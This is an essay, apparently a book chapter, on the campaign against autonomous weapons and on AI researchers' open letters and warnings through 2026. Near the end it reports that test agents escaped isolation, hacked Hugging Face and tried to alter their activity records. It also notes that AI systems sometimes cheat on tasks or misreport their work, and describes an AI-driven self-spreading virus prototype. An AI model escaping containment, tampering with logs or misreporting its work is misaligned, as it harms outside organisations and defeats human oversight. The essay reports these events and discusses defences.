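Unlike Drexler's assemblers, armed robots already existed when Noel Sharkey began to warn about them. Sharkey was a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, known to British television viewers as a judge on *Robot Wars*. In August 2007 he wrote in *The Guardian* that armies wanted to let machines decide whom to kill, and he called for international rules. The United States had just sent three robots with machine guns to Iraq. Soldiers controlled them remotely, but Sharkey had read American plans for robots that would need less and less supervision, and he knew how poorly robots could interpret what their cameras recorded.

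In 2012 the Pentagon defined an autonomous weapon, roughly, as one that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once activated. A drone whose crew chooses each target does not count, even if a computer flies it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, argues in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that people who use such weapons will probably not know whom or what they will strike, or when and where.

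### How the campaign began

In September 2009 Sharkey founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control with the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow. They wanted governments to discuss banning armed autonomous machines. They also wanted limits on remotely controlled ones and a ban on unmanned weapons in space or carrying nuclear warheads. For about three years the large humanitarian organisations did very little about the issue.

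The political scientist Charli Carpenter studied why campaigning organisations take up some causes and ignore others. For her book *"Lost" Causes* (2014), she used surveys, interviews and focus groups with people who worked in human rights, humanitarian aid and arms control. She found that a few well-connected organisations largely decide which problems get a campaign, because smaller groups and sympathetic governments wait for them to act. These well-connected organisations consider how much harm a problem does, but also whether it fits their existing work, who else is involved and who is asking them to act.

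Killer robots did badly on most of these tests. They sounded like science fiction and had not yet killed any civilians, and specialists in weapons campaigns were busy with the 2008 treaty against cluster bombs. Sharkey's committee knew about robots but had few contacts among these specialists. Article 36, a small British group with such contacts, called for a ban in 2012. That November, Human Rights Watch, which had helped to lead the campaigns against landmines and cluster bombs, published the report *Losing Humanity*. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in London in April 2013, with Sharkey's committee among its founding members.

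Carpenter's explanation is convincing because the technology had changed little since 2009. Working with humanitarian groups gave the roboticists the influence that Wiener had not gained through the unions, but it also narrowed their original programme. The new campaign concentrated on protecting people from autonomous weapons and left out remotely controlled weapons and most of the committee's concerns about space and nuclear arms.

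### Telling civilians from combatants

The laws of war require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid harming civilians out of proportion to the military gain. Sharkey argued that robots could do neither. A programmer would need a precise definition of a civilian, but the law mostly defines civilians as people who are not combatants. *Losing Humanity* described a frightened mother running towards a soldier and shouting at her children, who are playing with toy guns near him. A person would probably understand the scene, but a robot might detect two armed figures and a third charging.

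Even accurate software can kill many civilians if fighters are rare. Suppose a town of 10,000 people contains 100 fighters, and a machine classifies 99 per cent of each group correctly. It will identify 99 fighters but also mistake 99 of the 9,900 civilians for fighters, so half the people it attacks will be civilians. If engineers cut its error rate for civilians from one in 100 to one in 1,000, it will still attack about ten civilians.

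This argument therefore weakens as the technology improves, though test results may not predict performance in war, where fighters hide and change their clothes. Machines also still struggle to interpret context. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told the American broadcaster NPR in November 2026 that there was still an incredibly high risk that such systems would misidentify targets, according to International Business Times UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Every machine running the same software may repeat its misreading of a gesture, whereas one soldier's mistake affects one patrol.

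Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thought that robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), which grew out of research for the US Army, he pointed out that a robot need not shoot first to protect itself. It would not feel fear or want revenge for a dead friend, and it could report soldiers who broke the law. He cited a 2006 Army survey in which only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of Marines in Iraq agreed that they should treat civilians with dignity and respect.

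Arkin designed what he called an ethical governor, a program that would check every attack before the robot fired. The robot could attack only if its orders required it to and the attack broke none of the prohibitions in its memory. The governor would then compare the available weapons and firing positions to find a combination that would destroy the target with an acceptable level of harm to civilians. If it found none, the robot would hold its fire. A named person would also have to accept responsibility before the mission began.

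The governor relies on other software to identify the target. If that software labels a farmer as a fighter, the governor will allow the attack, so Arkin's design does not solve Sharkey's problem. Arkin knew that nobody had solved it, and he supported a moratorium until robots could do at least as well as soldiers. He was right to compare robots with real soldiers rather than perfect ones. But an army could also fit his governor to a weapon that a soldier fires, to block unlawful shots. The army would then keep the soldier's judgement and still get much of the governor's benefit.

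### Accountability, dignity and cheap weapons

Sparrow set out the problem of accountability in his 2007 article *Killer Robots*. In his example, an autonomous weapon deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could act unpredictably. The commander sent it into battle but did not choose that target, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Sparrow concluded that nobody could justly be held responsible for the bombing, and that it is wrong to fight a war under those conditions.

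A government could answer that the law can assign responsibility in advance, even for unintended damage, as it did with Robert Tappan Morris and his Internet worm. Sparrow thought it unfair to blame a commander for something beyond his control, but a commander who dislikes the risk can decline to use the weapon. Armies also hold few people to account for human mistakes. In 2015 an American aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The American military disciplined 16 service members but charged none with a crime. Accurate machines would reduce such mistakes, but only a change in the law would settle who is responsible for the rest.

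Other critics hold that letting a machine decide to kill is wrong even if it makes no mistakes. Asaro argued in 2012 that taking a life lawfully requires a person to consider the reasons for and against it. Christof Heyns, a South African law professor who reported to the United Nations on unlawful killings, argued similarly in 2013 and asked every country to adopt a moratorium on such weapons. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, said in 2026 that a machine "should never have the power to decide whether a person lives or dies", according to Fakti.bg. Weizenbaum had earlier made a similar argument about judges and therapists.

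Better technology does not affect this argument, which makes it the best basis for a permanent ban. It is also the hardest to defend to someone who cares mainly about the number of deaths. If a machine would kill ten civilians where soldiers would kill fifty, a ban may lead to forty more deaths for the sake of a principle. It is also not obvious that someone bombed by a pilot from several kilometres up dies with more dignity than someone killed by a machine. Asaro's supporters can reply that the pilot could have refused to drop the bomb.

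Campaigners also argue that autonomous weapons will become cheap and spread. An army needs roughly one operator for each remotely controlled drone in an attack, but a few people could launch thousands of autonomous ones. In 2017 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, helped make a short film about this danger, in which swarms of tiny drones kill students. The UN human rights office has warned that armed groups and criminals could get hold of such weapons.

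This argument grows stronger as the technology improves and gets cheaper. Criminals would ignore a treaty, but a ban would at least stop arms companies from making the weapons by the million, and amateurs find mass killing harder than states do. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained chemists, but its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo underground in 1995 killed only about a dozen people. Small drones and image-recognition software are much easier to obtain than nerve gas, however, so the comparison is only partly reassuring.

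### The military case for speed

An army that relies on human approval may lose to one with autonomous weapons. Some targets leave no time for approval. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last two kilometres to a ship in under seven seconds, and navies have used guns that can detect and shoot at such missiles automatically since about 1980. Automated missile defence has the same problem on a far larger scale. In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, so a drone that can complete its attack alone is more likely to hit.

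Speed also creates dangers, as Wiener warned in 1960. In roughly half an hour on 6 May 2010, American share prices fell about 9 per cent and largely recovered, partly because trading programs reacted to one another. Stock exchanges now halt trading automatically when prices fall too fast. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, points out in *Army of None* (2018) that nobody could halt a war this way. Two countries' machines might start a war before either government decided to fight.

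The need for speed justifies autonomy better for a ship's gun than for a drone that hunts people through a town. The ICRC makes a similar distinction in its proposal, which would ban autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable or that target people directly, and would restrict the rest.

People can also lose control while still approving every attack. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of a *Guardian* report from Geneva, says that the United States and Israel used AI-based targeting systems for tens of thousands of strikes in Iran and Gaza. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day of the war. One officer approving them all would have had less than 90 seconds for each. Many officers no doubt shared the work, and planners may have chosen some of the targets long before, but under such time pressure approval may still become a formality.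 The campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, has widened its work to include systems that recommend targets to people.

### What researchers refused to do

AI researchers first spoke out on a large scale in July 2015, in an open letter released at a conference in Buenos Aires by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that studies threats to humanity. More than 1,000 AI and robotics researchers had signed it by then, and over 3,000 eventually did, along with many others, including the physicist Stephen Hawking. The signatories wrote that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", because the weapons need no rare materials and every major army could afford them. They compared themselves to the chemists and biologists who had supported bans on chemical and biological weapons, and asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control",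 which would still allow a ship's defensive gun.

In August 2017 the founders of 116 robotics and AI companies in 26 countries, among them Elon Musk, warned the United Nations that autonomous weapons could bring a third revolution in warfare. They did not explicitly ask for a ban, but urged diplomats to find a way to protect people. A group of UN experts was due to begin formal talks that day, but the meeting was cancelled because some countries had not paid their contributions. The experts met in November instead.

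These letters called on governments to act but did not commit the signatories to anything. In 2018 some researchers went further, after KAIST, a leading South Korean university of science and technology, opened an AI research centre with the arms company Hanwha Systems. In April the Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh and more than 50 colleagues from about 30 countries announced that they would not visit KAIST, receive its visitors or work with its staff. They wanted its president to promise that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons that lacked meaningful human control. He promptly did so, and they ended the boycott within a week. The promise required KAIST to change little, since the president denied that it had ever planned such weapons and the centre remained open.

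In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used AI to find people and vehicles in drone video so that analysts did not have to watch it all. News broke in March 2018 that Google was helping. More than 3,000 Google employees soon signed a letter telling the company that it "should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. Google's managers answered that the software only flagged images for people to review. Lucy Suchman, a founder of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, helped write a letter supporting the employees, which Sharkey's committee published.

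In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract, then worth about $9 million, and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The following month more than 2,000 researchers and about 160 companies and organisations pledged not to help develop, make, trade or use lethal autonomous weapons. The employees had kept Google out of some military AI work for several years, but Project Maven continued with other contractors, including Palantir, and grew into a system that many American commands use. Google dropped its promise about weapons in February 2025, arguing that democracies should lead in AI.

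The sharpest dispute came in early 2026 between the Pentagon and Anthropic, an AI company whose models the Pentagon used on classified networks. Anthropic would not allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded permission for every lawful use. His officials said they did not intend to use the models for either purpose, but that a supplier could not decide how the armed forces operated. Hundreds of employees of Anthropic's competitors Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting the restrictions.

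On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon that night and said it contained similar limits. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel order.

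Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but that the best AI systems were not yet reliable enough for them. He was making Sharkey's 2007 argument about reliability rather than Asaro's argument that delegating a killing is wrong in itself, so Anthropic could change its position when its models improve. Like Wiener, who refused to help with missiles in 1946, Anthropic could withhold only its own help, and another supplier was available the same day.

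### Twelve years of talks

Diplomats first discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva in May 2014, at a four-day meeting where both Arkin and Sharkey spoke. They met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. In 1995 its members banned blinding lasers before any army used them widely, which campaigners took as a hopeful precedent. But the members decide everything by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

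A group of government experts took over in 2017, and two years later its members agreed on eleven nonbinding principles, including that people remain responsible for what weapons do. In 2021 the convention's Sixth Review Conference failed to agree on negotiations. In a press release that UNA-UK reproduced, the campaign accused a minority that included the United States and Russia of holding the majority hostage.

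Campaigners then turned to the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. In October 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC called for a binding agreement by 2026. The following month, 164 states supported the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023). The members of the convention responded by extending their talks to 2026, still without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Stop Killer Robots suspected that some of them chose such a long extension to keep the subject away from the Assembly.

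Those talks produced a text in early September 2026, when nearly 130 countries agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. The experts also listed elements an agreement might contain, but left open whether it would be binding. By then 76 states wanted to start negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026).

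On 29 October the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, and China abstained. Every member state has a vote in the committee, but the Assembly normally votes again in a plenary session in December. Some newspapers, including Hürriyet Daily News (2026), wrote that the Assembly had already adopted the resolution. The Geneva conference met before December, and neither vote can oblige a country to negotiate. The number in favour had hardly changed since 2023, although the first resolution, which the United States supported, had asked for little more than a report.

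### Geneva, November 2026

The convention's Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that the 128 member countries begin negotiating rules. Supporters of a treaty wanted 25 days of talks in 2027. The United States preferred non-binding guidelines, to be written over five years, according to International Business Times UK.

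Russia stopped the conference from adopting an agenda on the first day. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* says Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, take part in the debate. Other reports say Russia wanted observers to speak only at the end of each session, and that no other country supported it. Diplomats spent much of the week in private, informal talks. Campaigners suspected Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine.

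Sources disagree about whether anyone has used such weapons fully autonomously. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) says that armies are now deploying them, for example in Ukraine, but experts told the German news agency DPA that they saw no evidence yet that fully autonomous lethal weapons were in use. An outsider who sees only the wreckage can rarely tell whether a person approved the strike. Any treaty would face the same problem, because an army could switch a weapon between human and automatic control by changing its software.

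The talks overran into the early hours of 21 November. According to HeadTopics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*, one diplomat said that only one delegation was actively opposing negotiations, but Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "nobody's innocent" and hinted that other countries were hiding behind Russia. Diplomats told *The Guardian* that Russia had acted in bad faith, while the Americans had looked for wording that everyone could accept. Reports of other countries' positions conflict. Antena 3 lists France and Germany among the countries that opposed a binding law, but International Business Times UK, citing NPR, lists both among those demanding a strict timetable for one. Ukraine, which has strong reasons to want such weapons, was among the countries that supported a protocol or were open to one, according to LB.ua.

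The members finally agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus over the next two years. The government experts will work on how existing law applies to autonomous weapons and other possible measures. In 2028 they will recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, complained that countries had again agreed only to talk while the weapons enabled atrocities, as Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported.

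Nakamitsu can fairly claim some progress, because the members have moved from listing elements to drafting an instrument and already agree on a definition. But the critics are more convincing about binding rules. Russia can block a protocol in 2028 as it blocked a mandate in 2026, and the experts could satisfy their new mandate with a document that only restates existing law. The delay also matters more than for most weapons, because armies will have built their training and tactics around the machines by then. Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries that spoke in favour of a treaty during the week.

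Those countries could write a treaty without the others, through the General Assembly or at a separate conference, as supporters of a ban on landmines did in 1997. The United States never joined the landmine treaty but largely stopped using the mines for many years, which suggests that a treaty can influence countries outside it. But in 2025, Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice that they were leaving the treaty because they feared an attack by Russia, which had never joined.

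## AI researchers' public warnings about their own systems

Most researchers who campaigned against autonomous weapons warned about how armies would use AI. Some also came to fear the systems they and their colleagues were building, even if no army ever used them. In 2015 they asked for more research, and by 2026 senior people at the leading AI companies were asking for a way to slow their own work.

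### Four appeals, 2015–2023

In January 2015, six months before its letter on autonomous weapons, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". Thousands of people signed, including the founders of DeepMind, an AI laboratory that Google had bought. They gave up nothing by signing, since the letter did not call for restraint.

In January 2017 the institute brought AI researchers to Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975, and the researchers agreed on 23 principles. One called for strict safety and control measures on systems designed to improve or copy themselves rapidly. According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, those who agreed included leaders of AI laboratories and researchers, such as Yann LeCun, who doubted that AI threatened human survival. Nobody enforced the principles, whereas a funding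 agency had enforced the biologists' rules for particular experiments.

The first request for a halt came in March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. Signatories of an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked every laboratory to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks at the University of Montreal, signed the letter, as did Elon Musk and Emad Mostaque, the head of Stability AI. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not. No laboratory stopped, and Musk started a new AI company that year.

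Two months later the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, issued a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 researchers and executives signed it, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, according to *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026). Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern neural networks possible, also signed. He had just left Google so that he could speak freely. In March the company leaders had been unwilling to endorse a pause, but the new statement did not ask them to change anything.

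### The Beijing limits

Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing in March 2024 for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series that had begun in England the year before. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed the resulting statement, as did Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. They wrote that contacts between scientists and between governments had helped to prevent nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War, which was an aim of the Pugwash conferences, and that humanity needed such cooperation again.

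The scientists named five limits that no AI system should cross. The first, on autonomous replication or improvement, was that no system should be able to copy or improve itself, or create new systems with similar or greater abilities, without explicit human approval and help. The others prohibited systems from seeking undue power, helping to develop weapons of mass destruction, carrying out seriously harmful cyberattacks on their own, and deceiving designers or regulators about any of these abilities.

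The replication limit leaves a large gap, because it allows a company to let AI do nearly all the work of building the next system as long as somebody approves. Wiener's argument about the off switch implies that this approval protects nobody if the work goes too fast for that person to check.

Researchers have since tested whether AI systems could replicate by themselves. Newer systems generally complete more of the necessary steps than older ones did, but completing them in a test is easier than surviving when people are trying to remove them. Jack Clark, in *Import AI 467*, describes a prototype virus built by researchers at Toronto, Cambridge and elsewhere. It runs AI models on the computers it infects and uses the models to work out how to infect others. Robert Morris's 1988 worm was easy to stop partly because it could use only the methods he had given it, a limit the prototype does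 not have. Owners can still disconnect an infected machine, and no AI system is known to have kept a lasting copy of itself running outside its owner's control.

The scientists met again in Venice that September. Fortune (2024) reported that they wanted countries to set up AI safety authorities and, eventually, an international body to ensure that states adopted model registration, disclosure and "tripwires" (warning signs agreed in advance). No such international body exists.

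### A prohibition on superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI that could outperform people at nearly every mental task. The prohibition would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and controllably. The Jakarta Post (2025) counted more than 700 signers at launch, including Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Prince Harry and former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. The institute later reported about 134,000. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign.

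The signatories' main evidence was the companies' own plans to build such systems within about ten years. CyberScoop reported that the dangers they listed included unemployment, loss of control and dignity, threats to national security and possibly extinction. Russell wanted developers to show that the technology was safe before they built it. He said that this time the signatories were not asking for a ban in the usual sense, according to The Decoder.

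The proposal is technically a moratorium, because it could end. But nobody has said who would decide that a consensus exists, and scientists may be unable to reach one about a machine they cannot test. The biologists who oppose mirror life face the same difficulty, but they can point to a specific organism. AI companies could keep improving their systems gradually without agreeing that any of them was superintelligent.

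### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking ability of about 1,200 AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet, but they coordinated through a makeshift message board, got online without permission, broke into the servers of the AI model host Hugging Face, and tried to alter the records of their actions. Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Anthropic then checked its own records and found that its models had broken into three organisations since April, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*. The damage seems to have been limited in every case.

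### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July, about a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, employees of rival AI companies published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people could understand or control. Competition discouraged companies and countries from slowing down alone. They wanted the US government to back international work on technical tools and oversight that would let the world "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

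The statement had 1,134 signers at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison. A first-day copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) shows 867 named signers and 267 anonymous ones. Anthropic employed 533 of these signers, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement.

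The signatories were still a small part of the workforce. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a rough calculation from LinkedIn figures that about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. But the signatories included many of the most senior researchers, who were in the best position to know how fast the work was going.

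The statement contained no measurements, but some signers gave evidence in the comments that akrolsmir copied. Alex Cloud of Anthropic wrote that he had written his own code a year earlier but now only gave instructions to Claude, the company's AI system, which also ran his experiments. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first stage of training for Claude, said that the models did more of the work every month and had significantly sped up his team's progress. Like Franck's committee in 1945, these people claimed to know of a danger that others could not yet see. An anonymous Anthropic employee wrote that politicians still suspected that claims about the systems' abilities were marketing, while staff were debating whether AI would advance itself beyond human control in two years or in four.

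The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet, which made it easier for people with different views to join. Dean Ball of OpenAI did not know whether the world would ever need to slow AI development, but thought failing to plan for it would be negligent. His colleague David Clyde feared every future he could see without a negotiated slowdown soon. Danny Sawyer of Google thought an attempt to set the pace could do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a prepared attempt would be better than one improvised in a crisis.

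Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants AI development stopped, thought the joint statement's wording was far too soft. In passages quoted by thezvi, he compared the signers to engineers who disagree about whether a bridge is likely to collapse and open their joint statement by saying the bridge could improve people's commutes. He also doubted that better security and oversight could control a machine that improves itself. His complaint about the wording is fair, since the signers never mentioned extinction. But a blunter statement would probably have lost many of the senior signers, whose names were the main reason it got attention.

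### Resignations and alarms in September

One of the July signers, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, resigned in September. He put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within ten years at 10 per cent and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance above 10 per cent, according to Geo News' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules* (2026). Paul Christiano, who had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and be made safe, now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. He announced he was joining the safety team of OpenAI's non-profit arm, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

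Fortune (2026) counted Coxon's departure as at least the fifth notable exit or mass statement over safety at the leading laboratories since 2023. Two other safety researchers, Josh Engels of Google DeepMind and Joe Benton of Anthropic, had moved to METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. These researchers' choices resemble those scientists faced after the atomic bomb. Coxon refused to continue, Christiano tried to reduce the danger from inside an AI organisation, and Engels and Benton became outside examiners.

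On 12 September Amodei said that the industry needed to slow down, though he did not say that Anthropic would stop. He warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards.

### How AI research might speed itself up

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026), published that month, set out the technical argument. Its 22 authors included Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They use "intelligence explosion", I. J. Good's phrase, for a period in which AI compresses years of its own progress into months or less. They concentrate on software because engineers can deploy a better program almost immediately but may need years to build a chip factory.

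In their account, better AI systems amount to a larger research workforce, which produces still better systems. If AI matched top researchers at today's running costs, a single leading company would already have enough computers to run the equivalent of millions of them, whereas the companies now employ thousands. AI does not yet match those researchers. It sometimes cheats on tasks or misreports its work, and OpenAI's best system failed some debugging problems that the company's own staff had solved. But Anthropic reports that the share of research work its AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 per cent to 26 per cent between March and August 2026.

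Good had left open whether each improvement would be large enough to sustain the next. Chan and colleagues discuss a quantity, *r*, that measures this. When AI does all the research, each gain in efficiency adds to the workforce, but the next gain is harder to find. If *r* is below 1, the added difficulty outweighs the added workforce and progress slows. If *r* is 1, the two effects cancel out. If *r* is above 1, progress speeds up as long as *r* stays above 1. In a simple version of the model, each doubling of efficiency multiplies the pace of progress by 2 to the power (1 − 1/*r*).

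| *r* | Pace after one doubling of efficiency | Pace after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.84 times the original | 0.18 times |
| 1 | unchanged | unchanged |
| 1.2 | 1.12 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.9 | 1.39 times | 27 times |

Chan and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that estimated *r* at between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. They calculate that if *r* stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing ten times faster than today within about 18 months of full automation.

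The estimates come from a small amount of data, gathered while people were still doing the research, and other constraints could slow or prevent an explosion. Researchers test ideas by running experiments on computers, and if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone cannot produce an explosion. Chan and colleagues say nobody knows whether experiments have to grow this way. Training a system can also take three months or more, some tasks may be hard to automate, and in fields such as biology AI may have to wait for slow real-world experiments.

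The researchers ask governments to require companies to report how far they have automated research, to prepare ways of slowing or pausing it, and to plan for the consequences. Their case for reporting is stronger than their case for expecting an intelligence explosion, because the companies hold most of the information that would settle whether to expect one, including how much computing power their experiments use. Reporting this information would also burden the companies much less than a pause would.

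### Keeping hacking tests off the internet

In October more than 200 AI and cybersecurity researchers, again including Hinton, Bengio and Russell, published a letter about the escapes. NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* reported that figure on the day of release. dpa-AFX later counted 463 signers from 34 countries, probably because more people had signed by then.

The letter cited the series of break-ins at outside organisations, which by then involved models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. The signers warned that later incidents would do much more damage, particularly to infrastructure, unless companies changed their practices. They wanted any organisation working with AI capable of hacking to keep it "air-gapped" (cut off from the internet and other outside networks) by default. They also asked for an international body to develop safer ways of connecting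 such systems. Companies would report containment failures to this body so that it could eventually publish them.

The researchers had better evidence of danger than Berg's committee had in 1974, because the accidents had already happened. Their main request was also much easier to carry out than a worldwide slowdown, since a company can isolate a test without waiting for its competitors. An air gap is harder to keep once a company sells the system, because many customers want it for work that needs the internet. Isolation also does nothing to prevent deliberate misuse. The proposed body resembles the emergency teams that governments and universities set up after the 1988 worm, but it would depend on companies reporting their own embarrassing mistakes.

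### The "MisAnthropic" statement

The next statement criticized Anthropic, one of the companies that had been warning the public. It appeared on 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety published it, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, though many reports connect it with the Future of Life Institute, whose founders Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre signed and promoted it. The signers said Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could slip out of people's control and put too much power in a few hands, "yet races to build it first".

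At least 80 people signed the petition, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, and a co-founder of Hugging Face. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) also lists Guillaume Verdon, a well-known advocate of developing AI faster who disagrees with Tegmark about almost everything else in this debate.

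The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) cited the company's conduct as evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic had dropped a promise to pause development unilaterally if its safety measures were inadequate. It told investors that each version of Claude could help build the next, a "virtuous cycle" that might give it an advantage. According to the same source, it also wrote in its share prospectus that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically faster progress caused by AI. The Center for AI Safety accused the company of trying to weaken bills in California and New York while supporting regulation in public.

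The signers asked people to reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". Aguirre went further and wanted the company to stop pursuing self-improving AI and support laws that would make its competitors stop too. Anthropic did not immediately comment to The National, but thezvi's *AI #196* reported that Amodei later replied to his critics at length on Twitter.

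The change of policy and the claims to investors are documented, and they are in tension with Amodei's warnings. The statement is weaker as a judgement of safety because it was not based on tests of Anthropic's systems or comparisons with its rivals' systems. Tegmark called Anthropic the guiltiest of the AI companies, but OpenAI had also announced a goal of automating AI research. Anthropic's warnings could still be true even if the company has been hypocritical.

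### What critics say, and how signers answer

Some critics believe talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues made this objection to the 2023 pause letter, pointing to the exploitation of workers, the taking of people's data and the spread of synthetic images and text. They wanted laws to hold companies responsible for these harms. Signers of later statements have tried to include both kinds of harm. Mathieu Lariviere of Meta, for example, signed "Pacing the Frontier" with a comment about harms ranging from discrimination and loss of privacy to the loss of human control. The objection has been weaker since July 2026, because AI systems acting outside their makers' control are now also a present harm, although a small one compared with the others.

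Others suspect the companies' motives. Victor Tangermann, in *In Excelsis AI*, argued that AI leaders gain from frightening investors, because a technology that could overwhelm humanity also sounds extremely valuable. New rules might also favour large companies that can afford to comply with them. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI signed the July statement despite fearing that companies would capture the regulators, and Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use badly written rules to slow everyone except a company it favoured. Self-interest may well affect what chief executives say just before selling shares, but it does not explain well the warnings of Coxon, who gave up his job at an AI company, or of Hinton and Bengio, who work at universities and ask for restrictions the companies have not accepted.

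The evidence is a harder problem for the signers. Coxon's 10 per cent is a personal judgement, because there are no past cases of AI destroying a civilisation from which to calculate a probability. Veiga quotes the 2026 International AI Safety Report, a review guided by more than 100 independent experts. The report called the likelihood and timing of a loss of control "unusually ambiguous" and found that existing systems were not capable enough to cause one. Some observers also pointed out that people had switched off certain safeguards before the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins. The computer scientist Cal Newport called the Anthropic employees' language deranged.

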